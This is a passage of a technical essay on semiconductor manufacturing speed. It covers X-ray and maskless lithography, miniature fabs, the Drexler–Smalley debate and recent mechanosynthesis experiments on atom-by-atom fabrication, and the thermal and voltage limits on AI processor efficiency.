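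Substrate's other figures are claims or forecasts. It says that one exposure will be enough for every layer of a 2 nm or 1 nm process, and that its wafers will cost half as much as today's. Van Gerven (2025), in *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*, reports a larger target of cutting the cost per wafer from an estimated $100,000 to under $10,000 by the end of the decade. Patel and colleagues estimated a saving of 25% with their own cost model, even under the most favourable assumptions. In their best case, chips would reach volume production around the end of the decade, after two years of process development, one of design and one of increasing production. Their firm has worked with Substrate since 2022, though they say the analysts who wrote the technical part had no access to confidential information. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, pointed out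 that Substrate had no product for sale in November 2025. The published results don't include how many wafers the system can process per hour.

X-ray lithography has failed once before. IBM made chips with it in the early 1990s, using light from a compact accelerator that was available 99% of the time. The main problem was the masks, which sat just above the wafer and cast blurred shadows. Their patterns were the same size as the printed ones, with no lenses to shrink their flaws. Meanwhile, optical lithography kept improving, so chipmakers had no reason to switch. X-rays also make shot noise worse, because the same dose contains fewer photons. The electrons that X-rays knock loose travel farther and blur the pattern, and X-rays that pass through the resist can damage the transistors underneath.

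If Substrate succeeded, the world would have a second source of leading-edge lithography, which could shorten the time to build capacity. Substrate would first have to learn every other part of a manufacturing process.

### Very small fabs

Some engineers want to make the whole factory smaller. Japan's Minimal Fab, which began at the national research institute AIST, uses wafers 12.5 mm across and machines about 30 cm wide. Sealed containers protect the wafer as it moves between machines, so the building needs no cleanroom. The exposure machine projects the pattern with an array of tiny mirrors instead of a mask.

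Companies already sell Minimal Fab machines, and developers say simple chips can be finished in days. This is plausible even with ordinary process steps, since a ten-layer chip would take 7 to 18 hours at the 42 to 110 minutes per layer estimated earlier for a lone wafer in an empty fab. Most of the speed comes from having few layers and no queues.

Minimal Fab makes features roughly half a micrometre wide or larger. With 13 nm lines, about 1,500 times as many features fit in the same area. Each Minimal Fab wafer has an area of only 1.2 cm², too small for a large AI die of 8 cm². The system suits sensors, simple circuits, teaching and research.

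Atomic Semi, an American start-up, has a similar aim. Its founders are Jim Keller, a well-known processor designer, and Sam Zeloof, who made working chips in a garage as a teenager. The company builds its own small machines so that it can improve them quickly, but has said little publicly about their resolution or speed. Emanuel, Choi and colleagues, from the University of Connecticut and the company SecureFoundry, describe a multi-beam electron writer, also for prototypes and small batches.

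Small fabs shorten cycle time and avoid the wait for masks. To make leading-edge chips, they would need a miniature version of every deposition, etching and polishing machine, each as precise as the full-size one, and nobody has built such a set.

### If exposure took no time

A faster way of printing may not make chips arrive much sooner, because printing only leaves a stencil of resist on the wafer, and the fab still has to etch, deposit, heat, clean and measure. Suppose a wafer has 100 mask layers and takes 120 days to make, and each exposure takes 16 seconds. The table shows how much time the fab would save by removing the exposures, then also the rest of the work at the scanner, and then also the queue for the scanner.

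| What takes no time | Time saved per layer | Total saved | Cycle time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing one wafer | 16 seconds | 27 minutes | 120 days |
| Exposing a lot of 25 wafers | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 119.5 days |
| Coating, exposing, baking and developing the lot | 45 minutes | 3 days | 117 days |
| The same, plus a two-hour queue | 2 h 45 min | 11 days | 109 days |
| The same, plus a six-hour queue | 6 h 45 min | 28 days | 92 days |

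Instant exposure alone cuts the wafer's time in the fab by less than half a percent. The last two rows assume that the queue also disappears. Six hours per visit is a long queue, so the 28-day saving is a generous estimate. Even with that saving, the wafer spends three months in the fab.

Instant exposure could also end up lengthening production if the fab's owner used it to start more wafers. Suppose the scanners were busy 95% of the time and all other machines 80%. With instant exposure, the owner could start almost a fifth more wafers before the other machines were also 95% busy. Based on the earlier one-machine example, the average wait at each of those machines would then rise from 4 process times to 19. The fab would make more chips, but each one would probably take longer.

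A printing method that produces finer features can save more time than a faster one because it needs fewer layers. EUV reduced the number of layers even though its scanners were slower than the ones they replaced. At 1.2 days per layer, removing 15 layers saves 18 days. The saving may be smaller in practice. Patel and colleagues note that fabs may keep some multi-step patterning because it produces smoother lines.

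### Prototypes and volume production

Direct writing saves more time before the wafer enters the fab. A leading-edge mask set takes two to three months, including data preparation, but the fab can start on the first layers while the mask shop makes the rest. In a survey reported by Semiconductor Engineering, a single mask was expected to take 9.5 days at 10 and 7 nm. Skipping the masks therefore saves between ten days and three months.

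The writing itself must not use up that time. If a design has 100 layers and the masks would have taken 75 days, the writer breaks even at

75 × 24 / 100 = 18 hours per layer.

A maskless machine that wrote one wafer an hour would need five hours per layer for five prototype wafers, or 21 days in all, and the wafers would arrive 54 days earlier than with masks. A full lot of 25 would take 104 days to write and arrive a month later than with masks. No existing machine can write leading-edge patterns at one wafer an hour, so engineers would gain most by writing only a few layers this way. A respin that changes five wiring layers, for example, would need five direct-written layers instead of five new masks. Engineers could also put several versions of a circuit on one wafer and test them all after a single pass.

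Maskless writing makes much more economic sense for prototypes than for volume production. A $40 million mask set adds $1.6 million to the cost of each wafer in a run of 25, but only $400 in a run of 100,000. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, with 100 layers each, needs five million exposures a month. That would take about 6,800 maskless writers at one wafer an hour, compared with 31 scanners at 220 wafers an hour.

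A company could still use direct writing to reach volume production sooner, by testing the design on a few written wafers and ordering masks only after correcting the mistakes. If this replaced one full respin, it could save several months and a large part of the cost of a second mask set. The company would then have to check that the chips printed with masks behave like the written ones, because the two methods leave slightly different errors in the pattern.

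## Whether building atom by atom could replace the chip factory

Even with instant exposure, a fab would still have to deposit, etch, heat and clean every layer. Atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of making products in which each atom has a specified place, would replace all of those steps. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would hold reactive molecules and press them against a growing part at exactly the right spot, so that bonds form only there. This kind of chemistry is called mechanosynthesis.

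Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the idea, lists the book's main claims. Each machine would position molecules to within about 0.1 nm and perform more than a million operations per second. Together, many machines would assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (about 2 hours 47 minutes), and a production system could double itself in the same time.

This would take an enormous number of machines. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation places one atom, a single device would need 1.6 trillion years, and finishing in 10,000 seconds takes

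(5 × 10²⁵ atoms) / (10⁶ atoms per second × 10⁴ seconds) = 5 × 10¹⁵ devices.

These devices would make small parts, and larger machines would join the parts into bigger ones until the product reached full size. Drexler calls such a plant a nanofactory.

A large AI die with an area of 8 cm² weighs about 1.4 g at the thickness of a standard wafer, so a kilogram is about 700 dies. A nanofactory that could make them would cut production from months to hours, with no masks and no queues. It could also make more nanofactories, so new capacity would take days instead of years. This argument depends on five premises:

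1. Chemistry by mechanical positioning works.
2. Errors can be made rare, or repaired.
3. The process can be fast.
4. The machines can build more machines.
5. Their products include working electronics.

Expert reviews haven't settled the matter. According to Open Philanthropy, the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that the speeds and error rates such systems could reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, though it gave the subject only a few pages and may have been criticising a looser version of the idea.

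### Chemistry by positioning molecules

The best-known attack came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In a 2001 article, he argued that a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and atoms would stick to them. Drexler and Smalley then exchanged four letters, which Baum (2003) published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

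Drexler replied that his proposals contained no such fingers. He argued that a machine only has to bring two reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do, because the atoms inside each molecule are already held by their neighbours. Smalley objected that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make a crystal of silicon or a piece of copper. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would use no enzymes or liquid, and would instead prevent unwanted reactions by controlling which molecules meet.

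Smalley's best argument, in his last letter, is that many atoms move at once during a reaction, and pushing two molecules together controls only a few of those movements. A reaction will occur, but usually not the one the designer wants. Drexler had said that the designer could then choose other molecules, positions or products, but Smalley thought reliable reactions would make up a "very, very short list".

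Some experiments already supported Drexler. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) cites a Japanese group that picked up single silicon atoms and put them down again by mechanical force alone in 2003, the year of the letters. The strongest evidence comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, longtime advocates of mechanosynthesis.

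CBN uses a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). An ordinary STM holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the current that crosses the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so the instrument can map individual atoms. It can also move them, but the results are hard to repeat because nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip.

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, got round this by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 µm tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes leaves a clean, flat terrace at the top, tens of nanometres across, to build on. Opposite the terrace is a silicon surface holding molecules that stand on three legs. Each molecule has a pair of carbon atoms at its head, capped with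 iodine. As the probe passes over, each molecule acts as a sharp tip and produces an image of the terrace. Once its iodine is removed, the molecule can also act as a chemical tool, which the team first used to pull single hydrogen atoms off the terrace, succeeding in 27 of 28 trials.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (May 2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported adding atoms. They worked in a vacuum at 4 K (−269 °C), on a terrace covered with hydrogen. They first used voltage pulses to knock off two hydrogen atoms, which left two silicon atoms with one free bond each. They then removed the iodine from a molecule, lined up its exposed pair of carbon atoms with the gap in the hydrogen, and set the voltage to zero. They repeatedly moved the probe toward the molecule and back, going 0.05 nm closer each time, and took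 an image after every approach.

At some point the image changed. Simulations suggest that the carbon bonds to one silicon atom, that the withdrawing probe then breaks the bond between the carbon and its molecule, and that the carbon pair folds down onto the second free bond. The team imaged the result using a fresh molecule nearby. They repeated the procedure to draw an X out of nine carbon pairs, and also added pairs on top of earlier ones to make chains of four atoms.

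| Step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Placing a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthening one pair into a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthening the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The images don't show directly which atoms are present, so Cowie and colleagues identified the structures by comparing images with simulations and by watching how each tool's own image changed. CBN hopes to sell the technology and hasn't published the underlying data, so it would be valuable for another laboratory to repeat the work.

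If the results hold up, Smalley was wrong that precise chemistry needs an enzyme and a liquid. The concern about reliability is better supported. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, without the covering of hydrogen, the same molecule delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%) and often tore out a silicon atom instead. Pushing two molecules together did cause a reaction, as Smalley predicted, but it was the wrong one about half the time.

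The same team then changed the molecule, as Drexler had recommended. They shortened its legs and replaced one germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond that had been breaking. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and in all 100 at 77 K. So positioned chemistry works for at least three operations: removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding pairs of carbon atoms. The list is still short, and all the results come from temperatures far below the room temperature Drexler assumed.

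### How rare errors must be

If each step succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects mistakes, a structure that needs n steps comes out right with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 48% | 0.07% | 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0 |
| 99.9999% | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 37% |

CBN's four-step sequence would work about 70% of the time at the reported yields. On bare silicon, Blue and colleagues could make planned structures only up to about five steps long, while the silicon channel of one modern transistor contains on the order of 100,000 atoms. Even the tool that never failed in 163 attempts may not be reliable enough, since a tool that fails nearly 2% of the time could also have such a run by luck.

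Heat would cause more errors at room temperature. An arm of stiffness s at temperature T trembles around its intended position by a typical distance

σ = √(kT/s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre therefore strays by 0.02 nm. Neighbouring atoms in a row on a silicon surface are 0.38 nm apart, so the arm would almost never reach the wrong one. An arm a hundred times softer strays by 0.2 nm, and about a third of the time it would be nearer to a neighbour than to its target. Cooling to 4 K makes the trembling almost nine times smaller. Drexler's machines would have to achieve the same accuracy through stiffness, which is why he designed them in diamond-like materials.

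Repair would help far more than a modest gain in accuracy. Suppose the machine checks every step, detects 99% of its failures, and can undo and repeat those steps. If each attempt at a step succeeds 93% of the time, a sequence of a hundred steps would then succeed about 93% of the time instead of 0.07%. A sequence of a thousand steps would still succeed only 47% of the time, because undetected failures accumulate.

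Researchers can already make some repairs. *Passivation of dangling bonds on hydrogenated Si(100)-2×1* (2017) describes putting a hydrogen atom back where a tip had removed one by mistake. Blue and colleagues once restored a planned pattern by removing a stray silicon atom. Errors in the carbon work are harder to repair. Something went wrong in 24 of the 351 attempts that Cowie and colleagues tabulated. In nine, the tool took a nearby hydrogen atom, which a second tool might be able to replace. Another eleven were one-off results that the team couldn't explain, which makes repairs hard to plan.

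A factory could also build small parts, test them and throw the bad ones away. At 99% per step, a part that takes 100 steps works 37% of the time, so the factory has to make 2.7 parts for every good one, which is wasteful but possible. A structure built from 100 such parts without testing them would take 10,000 steps and almost never work. Drexler's plan to join small parts into larger ones fits this strategy if the tests are reliable and the joining rarely fails. At a million operations per second, though, the factory can't stop to take an STM image after each step. It would need a test that takes less than a microsecond or one that checks a whole part at once.

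Living cells show that molecular machines can reach very low error rates. The enzymes that copy DNA correct many of their own errors, and further repair leaves only about one mistake per billion letters copied. Physics therefore allows accuracy of that order, but nobody has achieved it with mechanosynthesis.

### From one tip to billions

The fastest way to pattern a surface with atomic precision is hydrogen depassivation lithography. The physicist Joseph Lyding demonstrated it in 1994, according to Zyvex Labs. The tip of a scanning tunneling microscope moves over hydrogen-covered silicon and emits electrons that break the bonds holding the hydrogen in place. A gas let into the chamber then sticks only to the exposed silicon, because the areas still covered with hydrogen are unreactive. Researchers in Australia used phosphine gas in this way to make a transistor whose channel is a single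 phosphorus atom.

The tip only draws the pattern, and the gas fills all the exposed places at once, so the method should be much quicker than placing atoms one at a time. But *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives a tip speed of only 10–20 nm per second for atomically precise writing, or about 100 atoms per second. *Constant di/dz Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2024) reports that a higher voltage makes writing about ten times faster but produces lines 4–5 nm wide with rough edges.

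Zyvex Labs says that a better way of switching the tip on and off lets it write at 1–2 µm per second. Suppose that a tip moves at 1 µm per second and draws lines 0.77 nm wide, the width of two atoms. It covers 770 nm² per second, and a 300 mm wafer has an area of 7.07 × 10¹⁶ nm², so one pattern takes

(7.07 × 10¹⁶) / 770 ≈ 9.2 × 10¹³ seconds, or about three million years.

This is still several hundred times faster than the speed Tennant's law gives for such fine lines with 1995 technology. To finish in an hour, a machine would need about 26 billion tips. Each would have to fit, with its motor and wiring, into a square 1.7 µm wide.

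Larger tips would be easier to build. If each covered a square 20 µm wide, about the area one STM scanner can reach today, 180 million tips would cover the wafer and each would need six days to finish its square. Unlike the beams of an electron-beam writer, the tips wouldn't disturb each other, because their electrons cross a gap of less than a nanometre. Output should therefore rise in proportion to the number of tips.

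So far, engineers have put one tip on a chip-sized motor. Schofield and colleagues describe the next step as adding a second tip, then building an array of four or nine that manufacturers could copy many times. Each tip needs a drive voltage of around 100 V and its own circuit to hold it at the right height. The tips also wear, because metal atoms move around on them even at room temperature. The smaller motors should allow a tenfold increase in speed, since the mass of today's scanners limits how quickly they can react.

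A chip also has depth, and a micrometre of silicon contains over 7,000 atomic layers. If each layer needed its own pattern, even the machine with 26 billion tips would take ten months to build that micrometre. Most layers in a chip don't need atomic detail, so it would make sense to use the tips only where that detail is needed and ordinary methods elsewhere. The factory would then still need many of the process steps that atom-by-atom building was supposed to remove.

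Templates are a cheaper way to multiply the output. Zyvex Labs writes a pattern with an STM, lets titanium dioxide grow on the exposed silicon, and uses the oxide as a shield while a plasma etches the rest. The result is a stamp for nanoimprint lithography. The first attempt produced features of 8–10 nm, much coarser than the original pattern because each transfer loses some detail. Writing a stamp for one 8 cm² die would take a million tips 12 days, but the stamp could then print many wafers. The chips would have finer features but no atomic precision, and the fab would still have to carry out every other step.

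Light could also remove the hydrogen in many places at once. EUV light does this, but Schofield and colleagues report that it needs a dose of up to 18,000 J/cm², which is 600,000 times the 30 mJ/cm² used in ordinary chip production. At that dose, with 8 W of light reaching the wafer, one layer would take 18 days. EUV light can't place single atoms either.

None of this shows that Drexler's million operations per second is impossible. Today's tools are slow partly because centimetre-sized machines have to make atom-sized movements. A smaller machine is lighter and has less distance to cover. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler imagines molecules moving along a conveyor at 10 cm per second, spaced 1 nm apart. That gives 100 million reactions per second, which he divides by 100 to allow for everything else the factory has to do.

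Heat wouldn't prevent it either, at least for a kilogram at a time. The hydrogen transfer studied by Barrera and colleagues releases about 2 electronvolts. If placing each atom in a kilogram of carbon released as much, the total would be 16 million joules. Over 10,000 seconds, that is 1.6 kW, less than an electric kettle uses. So the low speed of present methods looks like a technical limit. Overcoming it depends on building machines thousands of times smaller than an STM, in such large numbers that the machines would have to build more of themselves.

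### The first machine that copies itself

If one device can build another, and both then do the same, the number of devices doubles each round. Reaching 5 × 10¹⁵ devices takes about 52 doublings, since 2⁵² is 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

| Time per doubling | Time for 52 doublings |
|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds (Drexler in 2015, for a metre-scale factory) | 14 hours |
| 10,000 seconds (*Nanosystems*) | 6 days |
| 1 day | 7 weeks |
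| 1 month | 4 years |
| 1 year | 52 years |

Even at one doubling a month, the growth would take only about twice as long as building one large fab, so the argument doesn't depend on Drexler's exact speed. The first device would have to be able to copy everything it needs, though. If each copy required even one part from an ordinary fab, the fab's output would limit the growth.

The doubling time in *Nanosystems* is at least consistent with the other figures. At a million atoms per second, a device places 10¹⁰ atoms in 10,000 seconds. The book's design for an assembly arm has four million atoms, as Rintamaki notes, so the device could make a new arm in four seconds. In the remaining time, it could make motors, conveyors, walls and controls containing about 2,500 times as many atoms as the arm.

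Present methods are very far from being able to build the first arm. Hydrogen lithography handles 100 atoms per second, a rate at which four million atoms would take 11 hours, but it only patterns a surface. CBN's method adds two atoms per step. If each step, including all its images, took ten minutes, which is a guess, four million atoms would take 38 years, and with a 93% success rate per step the arm would never work.

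Rintamaki divides the route into five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. CBN has reached the first and begun the second by building short carbon chains, though these lie along the surface. Nobody has made a motor by mechanosynthesis. Researchers would also have to learn how to detach a finished part from the surface and attach it to another part. Each of CBN's molecules delivers its carbon once, and the operator then moves to a fresh one, whereas a factory would have to reload its tools millions of times a second. The molecules also do not build the microscope, vacuum chamber or cooling system, which do all the positioning today.

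Bacteria are a precedent for self-copying. A bacterium, whose working parts are all molecular machines, can double in about 20 minutes, so 52 doublings take about 17 hours. Its ribosomes, which build proteins, each add only about 20 amino acids per second, so self-copying doesn't require Drexler's speeds. Ribosomes show that molecules can build other molecules from coded instructions, and advocates often cite them as proof that atomically precise manufacturing is possible. They are much weaker evidence for stiff machines in a vacuum, because they work in water, with soft materials, and rely on heat to shake their ingredients into place. Rintamaki, who is otherwise sympathetic to Drexler, makes the same objection.

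The British physicist Richard Jones has developed this argument furthest, in the book *Soft Machines* and elsewhere. In Jones's view, scaled-down gears and bearings would work poorly at the nanometre scale because molecules constantly jostle and surfaces stick together. Biological machines work at that scale because they are flexible and make use of the jostling. According to Open Philanthropy, Jones thinks that some form of atomically precise manufacturing may well be possible, but doubts that anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones.

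This matters because Drexler's own route starts with a soft machine, something like a 3D printer made of self-assembling biological molecules and working in liquid. Drexler concedes that this printer would be too floppy to position small molecules, as the formula for trembling implies. The printer would make somewhat stiffer machines, those would make stiffer ones still, and designers would remove the liquid when they no longer needed it. Jones objects that each machine has to work well enough to build the next, and that nobody has described such a sequence in detail. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he hadn't written much about the move out of liquid.

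CBN avoids the problem by starting with hard materials and a large, stiff microscope. Its results are good evidence against the claim that hard machines can't do chemistry, but they don't yet address Jones's doubts about moving parts, because nothing CBN has built is meant to move. Friction is also an open question. Rintamaki found most of the calculations in *Nanosystems* plausible but was sceptical of the ones for whole factories, partly because later studies of nanometre-scale machinery found sources of friction that Drexler hadn't included. The book also assumes that a broken part fails quickly and noticeably. Undetected damage could pass into the machines a factory builds.

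In 2015 Drexler didn't expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might manage it. That effort didn't happen on the scale he wanted, so the lack of a nanofactory today is only weak evidence against him. Nobody knows how long it will take to achieve the first doubling, and the six days that follow it don't matter until then.

### From placed atoms to working electronics

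To replace a chip factory, a nanofactory would have to make more than perfect diamond gears. It would have to make transistors, along with contacts, insulators and many layers of metal wiring. *Nanosystems* leaves out nanometre-scale electronic devices because quantum effects make them hard to model. The computers it describes are mechanical and calculate with sliding rods. A rod would switch in about 0.1 nanoseconds, and Rintamaki points out that modern transistors switch in picoseconds, up to a hundred times faster.

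That calls for a much longer list of reactions. Intel's processors use about a third of all non-radioactive elements. Drexler argued in a 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy that many of them are needed only for today's manufacturing methods, for example as barriers that stop materials from mixing in the heat. He thought a chip could manage with carbon nanotubes or copper as conductors, silicon, silicon carbide or diamond as semiconductors, and a few insulators. This is plausible, since a process that never heats the chip needs no such barriers. But CBN's published operations cover only carbon, silicon and hydrogen, and can't yet build a wire or an insulating film. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who has done related experiments, told Open Philanthropy that the method would only ever work for a limited range of materials.

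Placing the atoms is only part of making a useful transistor. Misra (2020), in *Atomic precision advanced manufacturing for electronic devices*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described three shortcomings of transistors made by hydrogen lithography. They worked only at very low temperatures, because at room temperature current leaked through the surrounding silicon. Their gates lay beside the channel instead of on top, which gave poor control. They came in only one of the two types that ordinary logic circuits need, because researchers knew how to place phosphorus but not an element with the opposite effect.

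Heat caused some of the trouble. Cleaning the silicon beforehand usually meant heating it to 1,200 °C, which would ruin any transistors already on the chip. Once the phosphorus was in place, the chip had to stay cool enough to keep it there, so the silicon grown over it had more defects than usual. Misra summed this up by saying that atomic precision does not mean atomic perfection. Testing one new molecule as a source of another element took about a year.

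Schofield and colleagues report in their roadmap that researchers have since found a low-temperature source of boron, which opens the way to the missing type of transistor. Researchers have also combined atomically placed layers with conventional circuits. With arsenic, about 97% of attempts to place an atom succeed. But the roadmap is mostly aimed at quantum computers and other devices that need few atoms in exact places, not processors with billions of transistors. Schofield and colleagues want faster tools because each round of learning takes so long.

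The work also needs experts at every stage. Wyrick, Gaunin and colleagues write in *How do we Make Scanning Probe Atom-by-atom Phosphorus Doping...* that nobody can yet give the instrument a design file and get a device back. Fuchs, Owen and colleagues (2023) write in *Scalable digital atomic precision lithography* that lines under a nanometre are easy to draw with a standard scanning tunnelling microscope, but that poor repeatability and accuracy have limited their use. After the atomic-scale work, the device goes to an ordinary cleanroom, where standard lithography adds its external electrical connections.

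Making electronics is thus a separate problem from copying machines. Atomic placement could still be useful well before nanofactories exist, for making a few critical parts of a chip that a fab otherwise makes in the normal way. This would add steps, so the chip would take slightly longer to make.

### Delays that would remain

Suppose that all five premises held, and a company owned a nanofactory that turned a design file into a working processor within three hours.

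| Delay | Today | With a nanofactory |
|---|---|---|
| Design | One to two years | Similar, or shorter if prototypes replace some simulation |
| Masks and wafer processing | Five to seven months | Hours |
| A full respin | About six months | Hours, plus the time to find and correct the mistake |
| Learning a new process | Years | Unknown, but each trial would take hours |
| Reliability tests | Two to six weeks | At least as long |
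| More capacity | Two to three years | Days, plus sites, power and raw materials |

Chip designers verify their work so thoroughly today because a mistake in silicon is slow and expensive to correct. If a new version took three hours to make, they could test designs by building them, as programmers test code by running it. They would still have to decide what the chip should do, write the tests and understand the failures. They would also need new design software and a new library of components, since none of today's standard cells would apply.

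Reliability tests might take longer than they do now. Accelerated tests rely on activation energies that engineers have measured for familiar materials. Chips made of unfamiliar materials would need new measurements, some of which would take months. Customers would still have to adapt their software and install power and cooling, however the chips were made.

With a nanofactory and six weeks of testing, OpenAI could have delivered Jalapeño in quantity about a year and a half after the first hires, instead of three and a half. The sixteen months before tape-out would then account for around 90% of the time.

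## How much room physics leaves for better chips

The delays described so far determine how soon each generation of chips arrives. Limits on the finished chip determine how many worthwhile generations are left. If chips can still improve by a total factor G, and each generation improves them by a factor g, then

generations left = log G / log g.

If chips can still improve a hundredfold, that leaves room for about 14 generations that are each 1.4 times as good as the last, or about seven that are each twice as good. If factories produce new generations faster, chips will reach that limit sooner.

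For AI processors, the most useful measure of G is the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs per joule of energy. Power stations have to supply that energy, and cooling systems have to remove almost all of it as heat.

### Why chips stopped getting faster for free

A processor uses most of its energy to charge and discharge tiny capacitances in its transistors and wires. Charging and discharging a capacitance C at voltage V costs CV². If this happens f times a second,

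power = C × V² × f.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, power per unit of area (power density) stays the same, even though the chip has more transistors and each one switches faster. This is called Dennard scaling. The table shows one generation in which every length shrinks to 0.7 times its old value.

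| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Same voltage and clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 0.7 |
| Power density | × 1 | × 1.4 |

Dennard scaling broke down around 2004, according to Igor Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. In 2004, Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because of its high power density. Markov adds that the industry had expected 10 GHz processors at the 45 nm node but got 3 to 4 GHz.

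The voltage stopped falling because transistors have to switch off. A transistor that is off holds back electrons with an energy barrier, and the gate voltage raises or lowers that barrier. Heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross anyway. The share that can cross a barrier of height Φ is proportional to exp(−Φ/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. To cut the current to a tenth, the gate has to raise the barrier by kT × ln 10, which at 300 K takes

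0.0259 V × 2.30 ≈ 60 mV.

At room temperature, reducing a transistor's current tenfold, or by one decade, takes at least 60 mV of gate voltage below the turn-on point. Engineers call this the limit of 60 mV per decade. If a transistor turns on at 0.3 V, its current with the gate at zero is at best five decades lower. If engineers lower the turn-on voltage to 0.21 V, the current is only three and a half decades lower, so the transistor leaks 32 times as much. At 85 °C the limit rises to 71 mV per decade and the leakage is worse.

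In theory, CMOS transistors can form working logic at voltages as low as 36 mV. In the Epoch AI study *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider this unrealistic because the current would differ by only a factor of four between on and off. They cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 V, with 0.2 V to limit leakage and another 0.3 V to deliver enough current. Today's chips run at about 0.7 V. Energy per operation is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage to 0.5 V would roughly halve the energy.

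Nvidia's Rubin processor illustrates the end of Dennard scaling. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that it has 336 billion transistors on two dies of the largest size a scanner can print. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives its rated power as 2.3 kW.

| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Change |
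|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 700 W | 2,300 W | × 3.3 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 336 billion | × 4.2 |
| Area of processor dies | 8.1 cm² | about 16 cm² | × 2 |
| Transistors per cm² | 10 billion | 21 billion | × 2.1 |
| Power per cm² | 86 W | 144 W | × 1.7 |
| Power per transistor | 8.8 nW | 6.8 nW | × 0.8 |

The power densities are somewhat too high because the power ratings include memory. Under Dennard scaling, power per transistor would have halved. Part of the shortfall was Nvidia's choice, since it first announced 1.8 kW and, according to Tom's Hardware, raised the figure to stay clearly ahead of a rival AMD chip.

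### Getting the heat out

An electric hotplate gives off roughly 8 W/cm², so Rubin's silicon produces up to 18 times as much heat per unit of area. Nvidia cools it entirely with liquid, which enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C (Parker, 2026, *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*). A litre of this coolant, three parts water to one part glycol, absorbs about 40 kJ as it warms by ten degrees. A 2.3 kW chip therefore needs about 3.5 litres a minute, and a rack of 72 needs about 250.

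The temperature of the transistors is roughly

chip temperature = coolant temperature + power density × thermal resistance.

If the transistors have to stay below 85 °C and the coolant averages 50 °C, the thermal resistance at 144 W/cm² must be no more than 35/144 = 0.24 °C per W/cm². In a die of standard wafer thickness, the temperature drops by about 9 °C across the silicon. That leaves about 26 °C for the layer that joins the die to the metal cooling plate, the plate, and the boundary between the metal and the liquid.

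Nvidia could gain another 20 degrees by supplying coolant at 25 °C, enough to remove over 50% more heat. It prefers warm coolant because outdoor radiators can cool it for most of the year without refrigeration. *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026) contrasts 0.1 mm microchannels with vapour chambers for the next version, Rubin Ultra. Microchannels bring a large area of metal into contact with the liquid. A vapour chamber is a sealed, flat box in which liquid boils over the hottest spots and condenses elsewhere, spreading the heat.

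Physics allows a single layer of transistors to shed much more heat than this. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford etched water channels into silicon and removed 790 W/cm² with a temperature rise of 71 °C. At Rubin's power density, the same channels would warm the chip by only 13 °C. The present limit is technical and economic, because data centres would have to pump liquid through millions of such channels for years without leaks or clogs.

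Stacking is harder to cool. Chipmakers want to stack layers because shorter connections save energy and time. But thin dies spread little heat sideways, the middle ones are far from the cooler, and the bonding layers between them conduct heat badly, as Electronic Specifier's *Thermal strategies for 2.5D and 3D semiconductor packaging* explains. Suppose that n layers each produce q watts per cm², that the cooler sits on top, and that each joint has a thermal resistance r. The lowest joint carries the heat of one layer, the next carries the heat of two, and so on, so the bottom layer is hotter than the top one by

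rq × (1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = rq × n(n − 1)/2.

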